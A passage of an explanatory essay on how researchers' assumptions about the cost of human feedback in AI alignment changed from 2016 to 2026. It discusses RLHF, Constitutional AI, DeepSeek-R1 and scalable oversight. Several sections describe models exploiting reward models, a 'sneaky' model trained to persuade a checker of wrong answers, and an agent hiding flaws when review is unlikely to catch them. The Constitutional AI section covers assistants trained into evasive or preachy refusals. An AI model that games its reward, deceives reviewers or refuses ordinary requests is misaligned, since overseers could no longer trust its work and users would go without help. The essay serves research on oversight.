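| Ziegler and colleagues, per summary task | 60,000 | Not reported | Freelancers |
| Leike and colleagues, agenda | No estimate | No estimate | The user, assisted by agents |
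| Irving and Askell, possible future project | Up to tens of millions | No estimate | Selected and trained people |

Ziegler and colleagues also didn't report what they paid for labels or computing, so readers can't compare the two costs as they can for the 2017 Atari agents.

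## Which assumptions were stated and which were unstated

An assumption is stated if a sentence in the text asserts it. It is unstated if no sentence asserts it, but a design or an experiment makes sense only if it holds. For example, researchers train a reward model to predict judgements that nobody has made. If a person could judge all 50 million steps of an Atari run instantly and for free, there would be little reason to train the model, so the design assumes that labels are expensive. The same experiments used neural networks that had to learn everything from scratch, but the method doesn't assume an untrained network. Ziegler and colleagues applied it two years later to GPT-2, a pretrained model.

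### How hindsight can mislead

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has changed since 2016. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines it as the search for ways to supervise models whose capabilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's, which has nothing to do with cost. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, attributes the problem to both the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of judging complex behaviour. A reader who starts from the 2025 definition may think the "limited oversight budget" of 2016 refers to the judge's ability, but Amodei and colleagues meant the judge's limited time.

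An omission doesn't necessarily reflect a belief. The 2017 experiments didn't use a language model as a judge, but the researchers may have had no suitable model. A year later, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) still described unrestricted dialogue models as far from human performance.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, noted that in iterated amplification the model can take the human's place in a fixed share of cases, or more often when it is confident. But Hubinger also warned that the inventors of these proposals might describe them differently. The 2018 paper is better evidence of what the inventors of amplification thought. In a parenthesis there, Christiano and colleagues wrote that a very sophisticated model might take over even the task of finding useful subquestions.

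Leike and colleagues mentioned unsupervised pretraining, the method OpenAI used to make GPT-2, in passing as one of two examples of how to learn from existing prose and video. They knew of the method, but this remark doesn't show that they expected it to change how many labels a developer needs.

### Eleven candidates

| Assumption | Status | Supporting text |
|---|---|---|
| Labels cost far more than agent experience | Stated | *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*: an agent's interactions are "often radically cheaper than human interaction" |
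| People can label only a few episodes | Stated | Amodei and colleagues: "we don't have enough time to provide such oversight for every training example" |
| Labels go out of date | Stated | "Efficient feedback" on Arbital: people must keep providing new feedback as the algorithm changes |
| A trustworthy but expensive evaluation exists | Stated in 2016, given up for some tasks in 2018 | Amodei and colleagues: "a reliable but sparse true approval metric" |
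| Most useful tasks lack an automatic check | Stated | Christiano and colleagues, in the paper on iterated amplification |
| Reliance on people falls as models improve | Stated | Leike and colleagues: the user does "a smaller and smaller part" of the evaluation |
| The learner knows little about language or human wishes | True of the early experiments, but not assumed | Christiano and colleagues: the model answers randomly at first |
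| A label carries little more than a score or a choice | Stated as a drawback | *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*: a few hundred bits per hour |
| Written principles cannot serve directly as a training signal | Unstated | *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*: contractors read the goal, but the agent does not |
| Label budgets stay at the scale of a research project | Stated once, for the researchers' own work | Ziegler and colleagues: "the total volume will be low" |
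| Computing per run stays cheap relative to labour | Unstated in 2016, contradicted in 2017 | Christiano's score counts every label as 1,000 episodes |

Some of the stated assumptions are narrower than they look. Leike and colleagues numbered only two assumptions behind their agenda: that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it. Neither concerns price. They wrote that feedback on every interaction is usually impractical because deep reinforcement learning needs so much experience. They therefore attributed the problem to a large N in the cost formula, not a large h, so agents that learned from less experience would ease the shortage of feedback even if wages stayed the same.

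In 2016, the example of a trustworthy evaluation was a user spending a few hours inspecting an office. By 2018, Christiano and colleagues were considering tasks such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, which a person could not evaluate in a few hours. They allowed that a person might be able to judge an economic policy after watching growth for several years. Good evaluations may therefore be possible even for these tasks, but they would come too late for an agent to learn much from them.

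The claim that people will do less of the work is about their share of it, and their total hours could still rise. Leike and colleagues compared recursive reward modeling to a company in which the user trains individual employees, teaches managers how to evaluate them and instructs the chief executive. If there are five levels, the first needs 1,000 judgements and each later level needs ten times as many as the one before, then the top level needs ten million. A user who makes 1,000 judgements at each level makes only 0.01% of those at the top, but 5,000 in all, five times as many as for the first level alone.

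### What the learner already knows

Christiano did not expect later systems to lack prior knowledge, as the agents of 2017 did. In "Human in counterfactual loop" on Arbital, he expected a sophisticated AI to predict its overseer from "very few direct observations". He went further in *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, another of his posts, which Arbital hosts as an undated copy. There he assumed that AI systems would eventually use data with superhuman efficiency. He expected them to develop enough conceptual understanding to learn the meaning of a new word quickly, or even to handle a task without any examples of it.

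Christiano was unwilling to assume that the concepts a system forms on its own would match human ones closely enough to serve as goals. His example was a system that learns to recognise scenes that contain people. If developers train it on human labels, a more powerful version should get better at predicting those labels. Others hoped that a system could learn without labels which scenes "really" contain people, and be right even where a labeller would be wrong. Christiano advised against relying on this until researchers knew more about such learning, and thought the issue mattered more for vaguer concepts such as "good".

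On this view, even a learner with extensive knowledge needs some labels to define its aim. Christiano mentioned an arrangement close to the one OpenAI used in 2019, in which a system first builds useful representations without supervision and developers then fine-tune it with supervision to produce useful behaviour. He gave this as a reason research on learning from feedback would stay relevant.

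Christiano's January 2017 talk takes the same approach. A code outline on one slide imports reinforcement learning from a module called "capabilities" and defines a "hopefully aligned agent" that takes an expert as its input (Christiano, 2017). The outline doesn't specify how much the learner knows at the start. The label counts from the early experiments depend on this, so the 5,500 comparisons per Atari game are a poor guide to how many a system with more prior knowledge would need.

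### How much a label can convey

A choice between two clips conveys very little information, which Ibarz and colleagues listed as one of two problems with learning from comparisons. Choosing among four texts, as Ziegler's labellers did, conveys at most two bits, so the 60,000 labels for one summarisation task contained at most 120,000 bits, about as much as 2,500 words of plain text.

The researchers treated the form of a label as open to change. In "Efficient feedback" on Arbital, Christiano suggested experimenting with different kinds of feedback to find the most efficient, instead of defining the problem around one kind of query. Ziegler and colleagues proposed asking people to make a correction or describe what was wrong.

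*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* also describes labels that no person had to give. The system paired clips of the agent's early play with clips from the expert's recordings and automatically marked the expert's as better. In these runs, a program standing in for a person supplied an initial batch of 500 ordinary comparisons, from which the system generated another 1,000 labelled pairs in this way. In Private Eye, learning from ordinary comparisons alone seriously hurt the performance of an agent that had started by imitating the expert, but adding the automatic labels prevented this.

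### Rules that only people could apply

The best candidate for an unstated assumption is that people had to apply written principles for the agent. For tasks without a built-in score, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* started from a goal in ordinary language and asked a person to judge how well the agent met it. For the Atari games, contractors read one or two sentences about each game and made thousands of choices based on them. The agent never received those sentences, and human feedback was "its only guidance about what it ought to do". In 2019, freelancers judged summaries by a similarly short list of rules, including that a summary is bad if it includes information missing from the text.

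Collecting labels from people on this scale made sense only if no available program could read these instructions and apply them reliably. This qualifies as an unstated assumption, and it was reasonable at the time.

The papers left open the possibility that written rules could sometimes replace labels. Amodei and colleagues discussed DeepDive, a system whose users write rules that each generate many weak labels. They also suggested making the reward function itself an agent that searches for cases the trained system rates highly but a person would rate poorly, though they noted that this agent would have to be more powerful than the one it checks. Leike and colleagues proposed reward models that take instructions in ordinary language. They pointed out that asking for coffee at eight every morning is much easier than demonstrating the wish by making coffee at that time for several days.

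Christiano had talked with AI researchers who strongly expected that progress in unsupervised learning would let systems understand and correctly carry out users' instructions in natural language. He called this "a very reasonable hypothesis" but was not yet persuaded that it was much more likely than not. Since he was openly uncertain about later systems, the unstated assumption concerned the systems available for the experiments.

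### Budgets and the price of computing

None of the methods depends on using few labels. Leike and colleagues worked out the cost of a $50 million annotation project, and Irving and Askell could not rule out needing tens of millions of interactions. Ziegler and colleagues came closest to planning around a small number of labels. They intended to collect labels in batches and, if necessary, retrain the reward model from scratch on all the labels so far, which was practical because they expected to have few.

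"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) describes a technical problem caused by the shortage of labels. The researchers tried to use a single network as both reward model and policy, hoping that what it learned as a policy would make it a better reward model. But the policy trained on two million texts, while the reward model had at most 60,000 labels. To keep the network good at both tasks, they would have had to train it on the same labels so many times that it would overfit and judge new examples poorly, so they went back to separate networks.

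The assumption about computing is harder to classify. In 2016, Christiano proposed the score N + 1000·F, which counted each label as equal to 1,000 episodes. If computing were the main cost, saving labels by playing many more episodes would not be worthwhile. A year later, he and his co-authors found that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour, so the two were already comparable.

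Whether the costs of labels and computing stay comparable depends on what developers do as computing gets cheaper. In the 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano said that the cost of getting the same work from an AI system tends to halve in about a year. At that rate, the computing for the Atari run would cost about 78 cents after five years, and labels at an unchanged $36 would make up 98% of the total. But a developer might instead spend 100 times as much on computing for a larger run, and if that run needed no more labels, labels would make up only 1.4% of the total. Christiano's score suits a developer who repeats the same run, but it would mislead one who spends more on computing without needing more labels.

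### Forecast, complaint or design condition

A statement that people can label only a few episodes can mean three things. It may be a forecast that human feedback will remain a bottleneck, a complaint that its cost is holding up current experiments, or a design condition, which is a deliberately demanding requirement that a method should meet whether or not labels turn out to be scarce. If labels became cheap, the forecast would be wrong and the complaint would be out of date, but a method designed for scarce labels would still work.

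Christiano's posts contain evidence for each reading. In "Efficient feedback", he complained that cost "certainly seems to be an obstacle" to experiments, but predicted only that it "may be" one in the long term.

Arbital's copy of the post on unsupervised learning contains the best evidence for a design condition. Christiano recommended that researchers plan for systems similar to the reinforcement learning of the time, but more efficient with data and able to handle more domains. He called this a methodological claim and "not a strong prediction about the future of machine learning". He argued that researchers could understand existing techniques better and experiment on them, and that the work would be especially relevant if controlling AI became important surprisingly soon. He also wanted researchers to change their approach as unsupervised learning improved.

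That post is about whether to rely on feedback at all, so it is only indirect evidence that he was setting a design condition on the price of feedback. But it fits his wish for oversight that would hold up in extreme cases and still be fairly cheap. His proposals are therefore best read as setting a design condition, and his remarks about experiments as a complaint. His later exchange with Wei Dai comes closer to a forecast, but it concerned the computing cost of an AI-assisted overseer, not people's wages.

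The strongest evidence that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treated scarcity as a design condition is the Atari experiment it proposed. Atari games provide rewards automatically, so researchers would have to hide most of them to create a shortage. The paper also describes a practical problem with a cleaning robot, which is that people don't have enough time to oversee every training example. It says a solution would probably be useful for reinforcement learning in general, apart from any benefit to safety. None of this is a forecast of how long the problem would last.

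"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) begins by calling the direct use of human feedback as a reward prohibitively expensive, and ends by reporting diminishing returns from further reducing the amount of feedback needed. It also sets a more demanding long-term goal, that learning a task from human preferences should be no harder than learning it from a programmed reward, so that developers can use powerful systems to serve complex human values and not just simple goals.

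In "AI safety via debate," Irving and colleagues treated the price of labels as a detail with a known solution. They listed "Human time is expensive" as one of five complications that their basic model left out, along with questions too long to show to a person. Their solution was to train a predictor to judge most of the debates. They expected it to need less data than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. Researchers could check the predictor by showing the same debates to a person.

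Christiano and colleagues came closer to a forecast in their paper on iterated amplification, where they expected realistic tasks to need far more human decisions than their toy problems. But needing more labels does not mean that labeling would remain a bottleneck.

Leike and colleagues treated it as an open question whether developers could afford enough labels. They warned that their agenda might fail and that readers should not treat it as a plan for solving the alignment problem. Their one firm condition, much like Christiano's for ALBA, was that an aligned agent should cost no more to train and perform no worse than agents trained in other ways. Cheaper labels make this condition easier to meet, but no particular price guarantees it, because the standard is what competitors spend.

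### What the authors revised

Christiano and Amodei revised their view of the cost of human feedback within a year. They co-wrote both "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), which treated expensive evaluation as a central safety problem, and "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), which reported diminishing returns from reducing the number of labels needed, at least for quick judgements by non-experts.

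In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues were among those who reconsidered how fresh labels need to be. They wrote that they had "initially believed online data collection would be crucial", so they had asked Scale for very fast answers in all their experiments, including those that trained only on texts from the original GPT-2, where speed didn't matter. Scale had to make significant changes to its usual quality checks to keep up.

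Ziegler and colleagues thought online data collection had been necessary for their best summaries, but blamed it for lowering the quality of the labels.

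## How the assumptions fared, 2020–2026

Ziegler and colleagues came to suspect that demanding fast labels had made the labels worse. Several of them tested this the following year. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) again trained models to summarise Reddit posts, but sent comparisons to labellers in large batches and retrained the models between batches.

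### As many labels as before, made more carefully

New labellers went through paid training, asked questions in a shared chat room and got regular feedback, and the researchers let the weakest ones go. Labellers earned an hourly wage, so they gained nothing by rushing, as some freelancers had apparently done in 2019. Before seeing the post or comparing two summaries of it, they wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss.

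The dataset contains 64,832 comparisons, about as many labels as Ziegler and colleagues had used for Reddit posts. On a sample of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Unlike the 2019 models, which had learned mostly to copy whole sentences, the new ones didn't rely on copying. People preferred the larger model's summaries to those by the original posters about 65% of the time, after a correction for length. The models were also much larger than in 2019, so better labels can't explain all of the improvement. But since the number of labels had barely changed, a shortage of them was probably not what had made the earlier summaries poor.

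Doubling the number of labeled comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, whereas doubling the size of the reward model raised it by 1.8%. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons is three doublings, so the last seven-eighths of the labels raised accuracy by roughly 3.3%.

Old labels also stayed useful for longer than in the Atari experiments, where the reward model had stopped using almost half of its labels by the end of a day. Stiennon and colleagues trained every new reward model on all the labels collected so far, and the final one still used 10,790 comparisons involving summaries by their earliest model. This is probably because a pretrained model writes recognisable summaries from the start, while an agent learning Pong has to improve before it can reach most of the game. Labels could still go out of date, however. When the researchers trained models very hard against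 an earlier reward model, it eventually gave higher scores to summaries that people liked less.

The labels took "thousands of labeler hours", and the final training of the larger model took the equivalent of about 320 days on one graphics processor. The paper doesn't give prices, but if the labelling took 3,000 hours at $15 an hour and a graphics processor cost $2 an hour, the labels cost $45,000 and the training run about $15,400. With a million episodes in the run, one label cost as much as 45 episodes, far fewer than the 1,000 in Christiano's score. But labels made up three-quarters of the total cost, so at these prices reducing their number was worthwhile again. Their share was larger than in the 2017 Atari runs because each label took nearly three minutes instead of a few seconds.

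### Forty contractors and a general assistant

OpenAI next applied the method to almost anything a customer might ask. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, including Christiano and Leike, described the resulting InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from GPT-3, a far larger successor to GPT-2, and hired about 40 contractors. The training data included 12,725 prompts with answers written by contractors and 33,207 prompts for which contractors had ranked several of the models' answers. The final stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,144 prompts with no human labels.

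Contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Four answers form six pairs and nine form 36, so the rankings contained between 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The larger figure overstates the size of the dataset, because comparisons from the same ranking overlap so much that a reward model trained on them as separate examples memorized them after one pass. Still, a ranking of nine answers can convey up to 18.5 bits, while picking the best of four, as labellers did in 2019, conveys at most two.

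Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation. Teaching their largest model to imitate the contractors' answers took 4.9, and reinforcement learning took 60, which together is less than 2% of the pretraining. They give no dollar figure for the labels, but say that data collection and training, including experimental runs, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

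In the cost formula, pretraining adds a large fixed term, P:

total cost = P + N·e + F·h

If pretraining cost $5 million, reinforcement learning $90,000 and labels $500,000 (invented figures), the labels would cost more than five times as much as the reinforcement learning but make up only 9% of the total. Anyone who had already paid for GPT-3 had little reason to economise on labels, especially since labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model.

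The InstructGPT paper still calls it "prohibitively expensive" to have people supervise a model on every task, in almost the same terms the 2017 paper had used for rewarding every action by hand. The researchers again hoped the model would generalise. About 96% of the data was in English, yet InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code. The researchers showed this with hand-picked examples and did not measure how often it worked. Cost also affected the quality of the labels, since the researchers usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, although contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

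### Sixteen principles in place of harmlessness labels

In the experiments of 2017 to 2019, people applied the written instructions because no available program could do so reliably. Nine months after InstructGPT, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave the instructions to a language model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how they tried, without using any human labels about harm, to train an assistant that refuses harmful requests. Amodei, Olah and Askell were among the co-authors.

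The method has six steps:

1. The researchers train a model to be helpful, using human labels about helpfulness only. This model will often comply with harmful requests.
2. They give it a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer. They then tell it to criticise its own answer in the light of a written principle, drawn at random from a list of 16, and to rewrite the answer. They do this four times for each prompt.
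3. They train a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary requests.
4. The new model produces two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model reads both, along with a randomly drawn principle, and judges which answer fits the principle better.
5. The researchers train a reward model on these judgements and on human comparisons of helpfulness.
6. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant on the reward model's scores, as in earlier work.

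One prompt asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The helpful model recommended an app. It then critiqued its answer, noting that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and wrote a revised answer advising against it.

In step 4, the researchers take the probabilities the feedback model gives to "A" and "B" and use their ratio as the label. If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the label is 75% for A. This label shows how close the decision was, which a person's single choice doesn't. Graded labels worked much better than plain choices. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before answering, its probabilities were so close to 0% or 100% that the researchers had to limit the labels to between 40% and 60%.

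| Material | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 | None |
| Prompts meant to provoke harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Comparisons of harmlessness | None | 182,831 |
| Comparisons of helpfulness | 135,296 | None |
| Additional prompts for reinforcement learning | None | 965,442 |
| Comparisons to test the resulting models | 18,409 | None |

Models therefore supplied 57% of the comparisons used to train the reward model. There were still more than twice as many human comparisons as in the whole Reddit dataset. People also wrote the worked examples that showed the feedback model how to make comparisons. Unlike H′, the predictor of human decisions in the 2018 amplification experiments, the feedback model didn't need records of how a person had judged similar cases. It relied on what it had learned in pretraining about words such as "ethical" and "polite".

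Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels about harm. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human labels, because Bai and colleagues had changed their minds about what they wanted since collecting them. They had originally asked people only which answer was more harmless, and people rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new tests, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objection.

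Christiano had worried about labels that go out of date when the model changes. Labels can also go out of date when the instructions change, and they are just as expensive to replace if people make them. Bai and colleagues gave this as one reason for having a model do the labeling. A developer who rewrites a principle can have the model make 182,831 new comparisons without hiring anyone. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles because assistants trained for too long had become preachy, telling people who had asked about racism that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". New wording that discouraged overreaction seemed to help, though the researchers judged this by reading samples.

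### The price of a model's judgement

Other researchers had already begun to compare the prices of human and machine labels. *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?* (2021) reports that reaching the same final performance on a range of language tasks costs 50% to 96% less with labels from GPT-3 than with human labels.

By 2024 the cost difference for a single label was much larger. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) uses the price of a Google annotation service, 11 cents per 50 words, and assumes an example of 304 words. One human label then costs about 67 cents, some 90 times the cost of an Atari comparison in 2017. OpenAI charged a quarter of a cent for its GPT-4o model to read 1,000 tokens, or word fragments. The 304-word example is about 400 tokens, so GPT-4o could read it for about a tenth of a cent.

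In the paper's proposed method, people label 15% of the examples and a reward model labels the rest. This cuts the cost per example to about 10 cents, less than a sixth of the original. Human labels still make up more than 99% of that cost, so a cheaper model would save almost nothing, and the only way to save more is to have people label even fewer examples.

At 67 cents each, the helpfulness comparisons that people made for *Constitutional AI* would have cost about $90,000. Having people make the harmlessness comparisons too would have added about $122,000. These are modest sums for a company that trains large models. Anthropic may have valued speed and the freedom to change the instructions more than the money saved.

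### How much human data will alignment need?

None of these projects settled how much human data alignment would need in the long run, and researchers were still asking in 2022. If developers need a lot of data, they must delegate the labelling, so they need ways to train and check many labellers and to catch anyone who deliberately mislabels data. If they need very little, they can examine every example closely and perhaps involve the public in choosing the examples.

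There were several reasons to expect that models would need less human feedback. Larger pretrained models learn a given task from fewer examples. Developers might use many labels to teach the details of a task, but need high quality only in the last few rounds. A model might also work out why one answer is better for people than another. In the extreme case, it would learn everything about how people evaluate its work without any labels, and a handful of labels would then be enough to make that evaluation its goal. The instruction "do what your users intend" contains very little information for a model that already understands it. This applies Christiano's old argument, that labels only need to identify what people want, to models trained on much of the internet.

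The first argument for needing more human feedback was that reinforcement learning extracts little information from each reward. Agents that started from scratch had needed tens or hundreds of millions of samples to play simple video games well. Even an ideal learner can't infer more about people's wishes than its data contain, and the amount of information it needs may grow as people give models harder and more specialised work. A model with precise information about how its evaluators work can also exploit them more easily. Developers who worry about this may prefer to supervise particular tasks directly, which takes more labels.

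Some researchers hoped to need only a few hundred hours of feedback, so that safety would add almost nothing to the cost of a model. Projects at the time used thousands of hours. Others thought developers would readily pay 1% of their training costs for alignment, which would make even a large increase in human data affordable. For a $1 billion training run, 1% is $10 million, enough for 200,000 hours of labelling at $50 an hour, or 100 times as much as in a 2,000-hour project.

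### Rewards that a program can check

Christiano and colleagues had written in the iterated amplification paper that most useful tasks have no training signal that a program can compute. Where such a signal exists, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to check whether each answer is right, so developers need neither a person nor a model to judge it. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described in *DeepSeek-R1* how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used this method to teach a language model to reason.

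DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero. On mathematics problems with known answers, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with the correct one. On programming problems, its code had to pass a set of prepared tests. A smaller check rewarded the model for placing its reasoning and its answer between the right markers, but no part of the reward depended on how it had reasoned.

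For each question, the model produced 16 answers. The algorithm compared each answer's reward, r, with the others in its group:

A = (r − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point, and the other 12 earn nothing. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A is about 1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same, so the model learns nothing about which was closest. A checker is therefore useful only for questions the model can sometimes answer.

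Each step of R1-Zero's training used 32 questions and 512 answers. Over 10,400 steps, a program scored about 5.3 million answers. A person with an answer key, spending five seconds on each answer, would have needed about 7,400 hours to score them. R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

In the terms of the 2016 papers, R1-Zero received its reward in every episode. Guo and colleagues didn't have to solve semi-supervised reinforcement learning, because h had become so small that they could set F equal to N. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes verifiable rewards as an improvement on human feedback that removes the need for it. This is true of R1-Zero's reward, but people had written the web pages and books used to pretrain the model, including a lot of mathematics and code, and someone had to supply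 the questions and correct answers. An answer key doesn't go out of date, so one correct answer can be used to mark any number of attempts by any number of models.

### What DeepSeek couldn't check

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, was hard to read, and was not very good at writing or general conversation. DeepSeek returned to other kinds of data to make R1, the model it released for general use. It collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards again, trained the model on examples that included writing, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

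DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. Its earlier model, V3, judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the researchers kept only the pairs with a clear winner. For safety, they used 106,000 prompts with answers marked as safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500, mathematics | 95.9 | 97.3 |
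| IFEval, following precise instructions | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval, general requests | 24.7 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard, difficult general requests | 53.6 | 92.3 |

The later stages hardly changed the mathematics scores but made a large difference to everything else. The last two results may overstate R1's ability, since models also judge those tests, and DeepSeek's judge had used ArenaHard's format to produce the 66,000 pairs. Even so, millions of verified rewards had clearly not made R1-Zero a good general assistant.

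Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek could have produced far more model judgements at little cost, but they used preference rewards only for the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because with more steps the model started to exploit the reward model. For the same reason, they used no reward models for reasoning tasks. For tasks without a reliable signal, such as writing, they had people create examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. Cheaper judgements would not have helped, because the limit was the reliability of the reward.

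DeepSeek made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning for software engineering because checking each attempt took too long. Feedback can evidently be scarce even without human involvement if tests are slow enough.

How much useful work a program can check depends on what people want from a model. Ouyang and colleagues sorted their customers' requests by type. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or answers to questions, which are easier to score automatically. That supports the 2018 claim, at least for one company's early customers. The balance has surely shifted since then, because models can now do long programming tasks that few people would have given to GPT-3. A program can check whether the code passes its tests, but a person may also care whether it is easy to maintain or contains a security hole.

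One proposal is to train a judge on tasks whose answers can be checked, then use it on tasks whose answers can't. In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Brown and McAleer describe a contest in which one model, the generator, looks for work that will fool another, the grader, which learns to catch it. The contest needs known correct answers, because without them nobody can tell whether the grader was fooled. Brown, who presented the talk for McAleer, acknowledged that the grader might become very reliable where such answers exist and fail elsewhere. Brown and McAleer also argued that a small amount of human feedback at the end of training won't be enough for agents trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, because a model may behave well only in the kinds of situation this last stage covers.

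### Better oversight for each hour of human time

As models took on longer tasks, some researchers returned to the 2016 view that the central problem was people's limited time. In the intervening years, discussions of scalable oversight had often focused on AI systems whose actions no human could understand. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that a different case matters more, in which AI systems take a great many actions and a person could eventually understand any one of them, but only by spending more time than the developer can spare. On this view, scalable oversight aims to get better judgements from the same amount of human time.

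When an AI agent changes a company's software, for example, a reviewer may have to read the surrounding code, the tests the agent added and the record of what it did to judge the change. A reviewer with a week might find a well-hidden security hole, but a developer with thousands of changes to review can't spend that long on each one.

Here is an invented budget of 10,000 hours:

| Time per review | Number of reviews | Chance of finding a hidden flaw |
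|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 120,000 | 5% |
| 1 hour | 10,000 | 25% |
| 10 hours | 1,000 | 80% |

In the earlier calculation, the cleaning robot gained by hiding a mess whenever the chance of discovery, d, was smaller than the effort saved, c. If c is 0.2, an agent trained on the 120,000 quick reviews learns to hide its flaws, while one trained on the 10,000 slower reviews learns not to. But if an AI assistant pointed the reviewer to the suspicious lines, and this raised the chance of finding a flaw in five minutes to 25%, the same budget would buy 12 times as many reviews of that quality.

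The best row depends on how many labels the model needs. If large models learn more from each label, developers may do best with far fewer, much more expensive labels. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* suggests that people often overlook this possibility, and it also distinguishes having too few labels from getting them too late. An agent that must wait for approval before a risky action loses time however many reviewers the company employs, and late labels are less useful for a model that has changed in the meantime.

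Experiments on whether AI can make reviewers faster or more accurate have had mixed results. In a talk from about mid-2024, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described several that he had worked on at OpenAI. In one, people planted bugs in code, and a model learned to point them out. The model got considerably better at finding such bugs. People picking out faulty programs did slightly better with its help, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

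In another experiment, researchers trained a model to make its work easier to check. They trained an honest model to solve school mathematics problems correctly and a sneaky one to get them wrong, and trained both to convince a small model that their solutions were right. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per problem became faster and more accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, people became less accurate at judging its solutions. Rewarding a model through an automatic check of its answers can therefore make human oversight more expensive, because the model isn't rewarded for writing solutions that people can follow. The model trained to be easy to check solved fewer problems than it could have.

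Leike said that people could usually tell whether a chatbot's answer was good, so developers could still pay them for most of the labels they needed and pay experts to label harder tasks. He expected both to stop working once models outperformed the best experts developers could hire. To study that situation in advance, his colleagues had trained large models on labels from much smaller ones. The large models clearly outperformed the small ones on ordinary language tasks, but hardly did so at predicting which answer people would prefer. Leike took this as some evidence that ordinary human feedback won't be enough for models that judge answers better than their labellers do, although he noted that people differ from small models.

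### Little data, or scarce judgement

By 2026, some researchers believed that alignment needed hardly any human data. They pointed out that pretrained models contain a detailed representation of what people mean by good behaviour, and that a written constitution seems to be enough to bring it out. Asghari and colleagues cut the number of labels about tenfold, which also fits this view.

Bai and colleagues had already found that a longer list of principles didn't improve the revised answers' harmlessness scores, which suggests that a few sentences can convey much of what developers want. But they tested this only for harmlessness, and still relied on people to compare answers for helpfulness.

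Other researchers think that human judgement is still the scarce input, especially for long or subtle work. Even at laboratories that use constitutions, people do much of the work of finding a model's mistakes. A model may also learn to earn high rewards without doing what people want, as DeepSeek found when longer training led its model to exploit the reward model.

An automatic grader can produce millions of rewards, and if its judgments differ even slightly from the users', each reward may strengthen the wrong behaviour. A person who carefully reads a small sample of the work may be more likely to notice the difference than a second automatic grader with the same blind spot. Amodei and colleagues proposed much the same role for people in 2016, when they suggested checking an unreliable proxy against a few careful evaluations.

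Much of the disagreement is about how to tell whether a model has learned the right thing. Christiano argued in his posts on counterfactual oversight that if a model can predict what a committee of thoughtful people would decide, the committee no longer has to meet. But people still have to meet sometimes to check the predictions, and to keep checking them as the model and their own views change.

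Better learning doesn't reduce the amount of this checking needed. A model might need only ten labels to learn its task, but a developer who wants 95% confidence that fewer than one action in 10,000 is harmful has to check about 30,000 randomly chosen actions and find none harmful. At an hour per action, this would take one person 15 years of full-time work. Automatic monitors and attempts to provoke bad behaviour can find many failures sooner, but neither provides the statistical guarantee that a random sample does.
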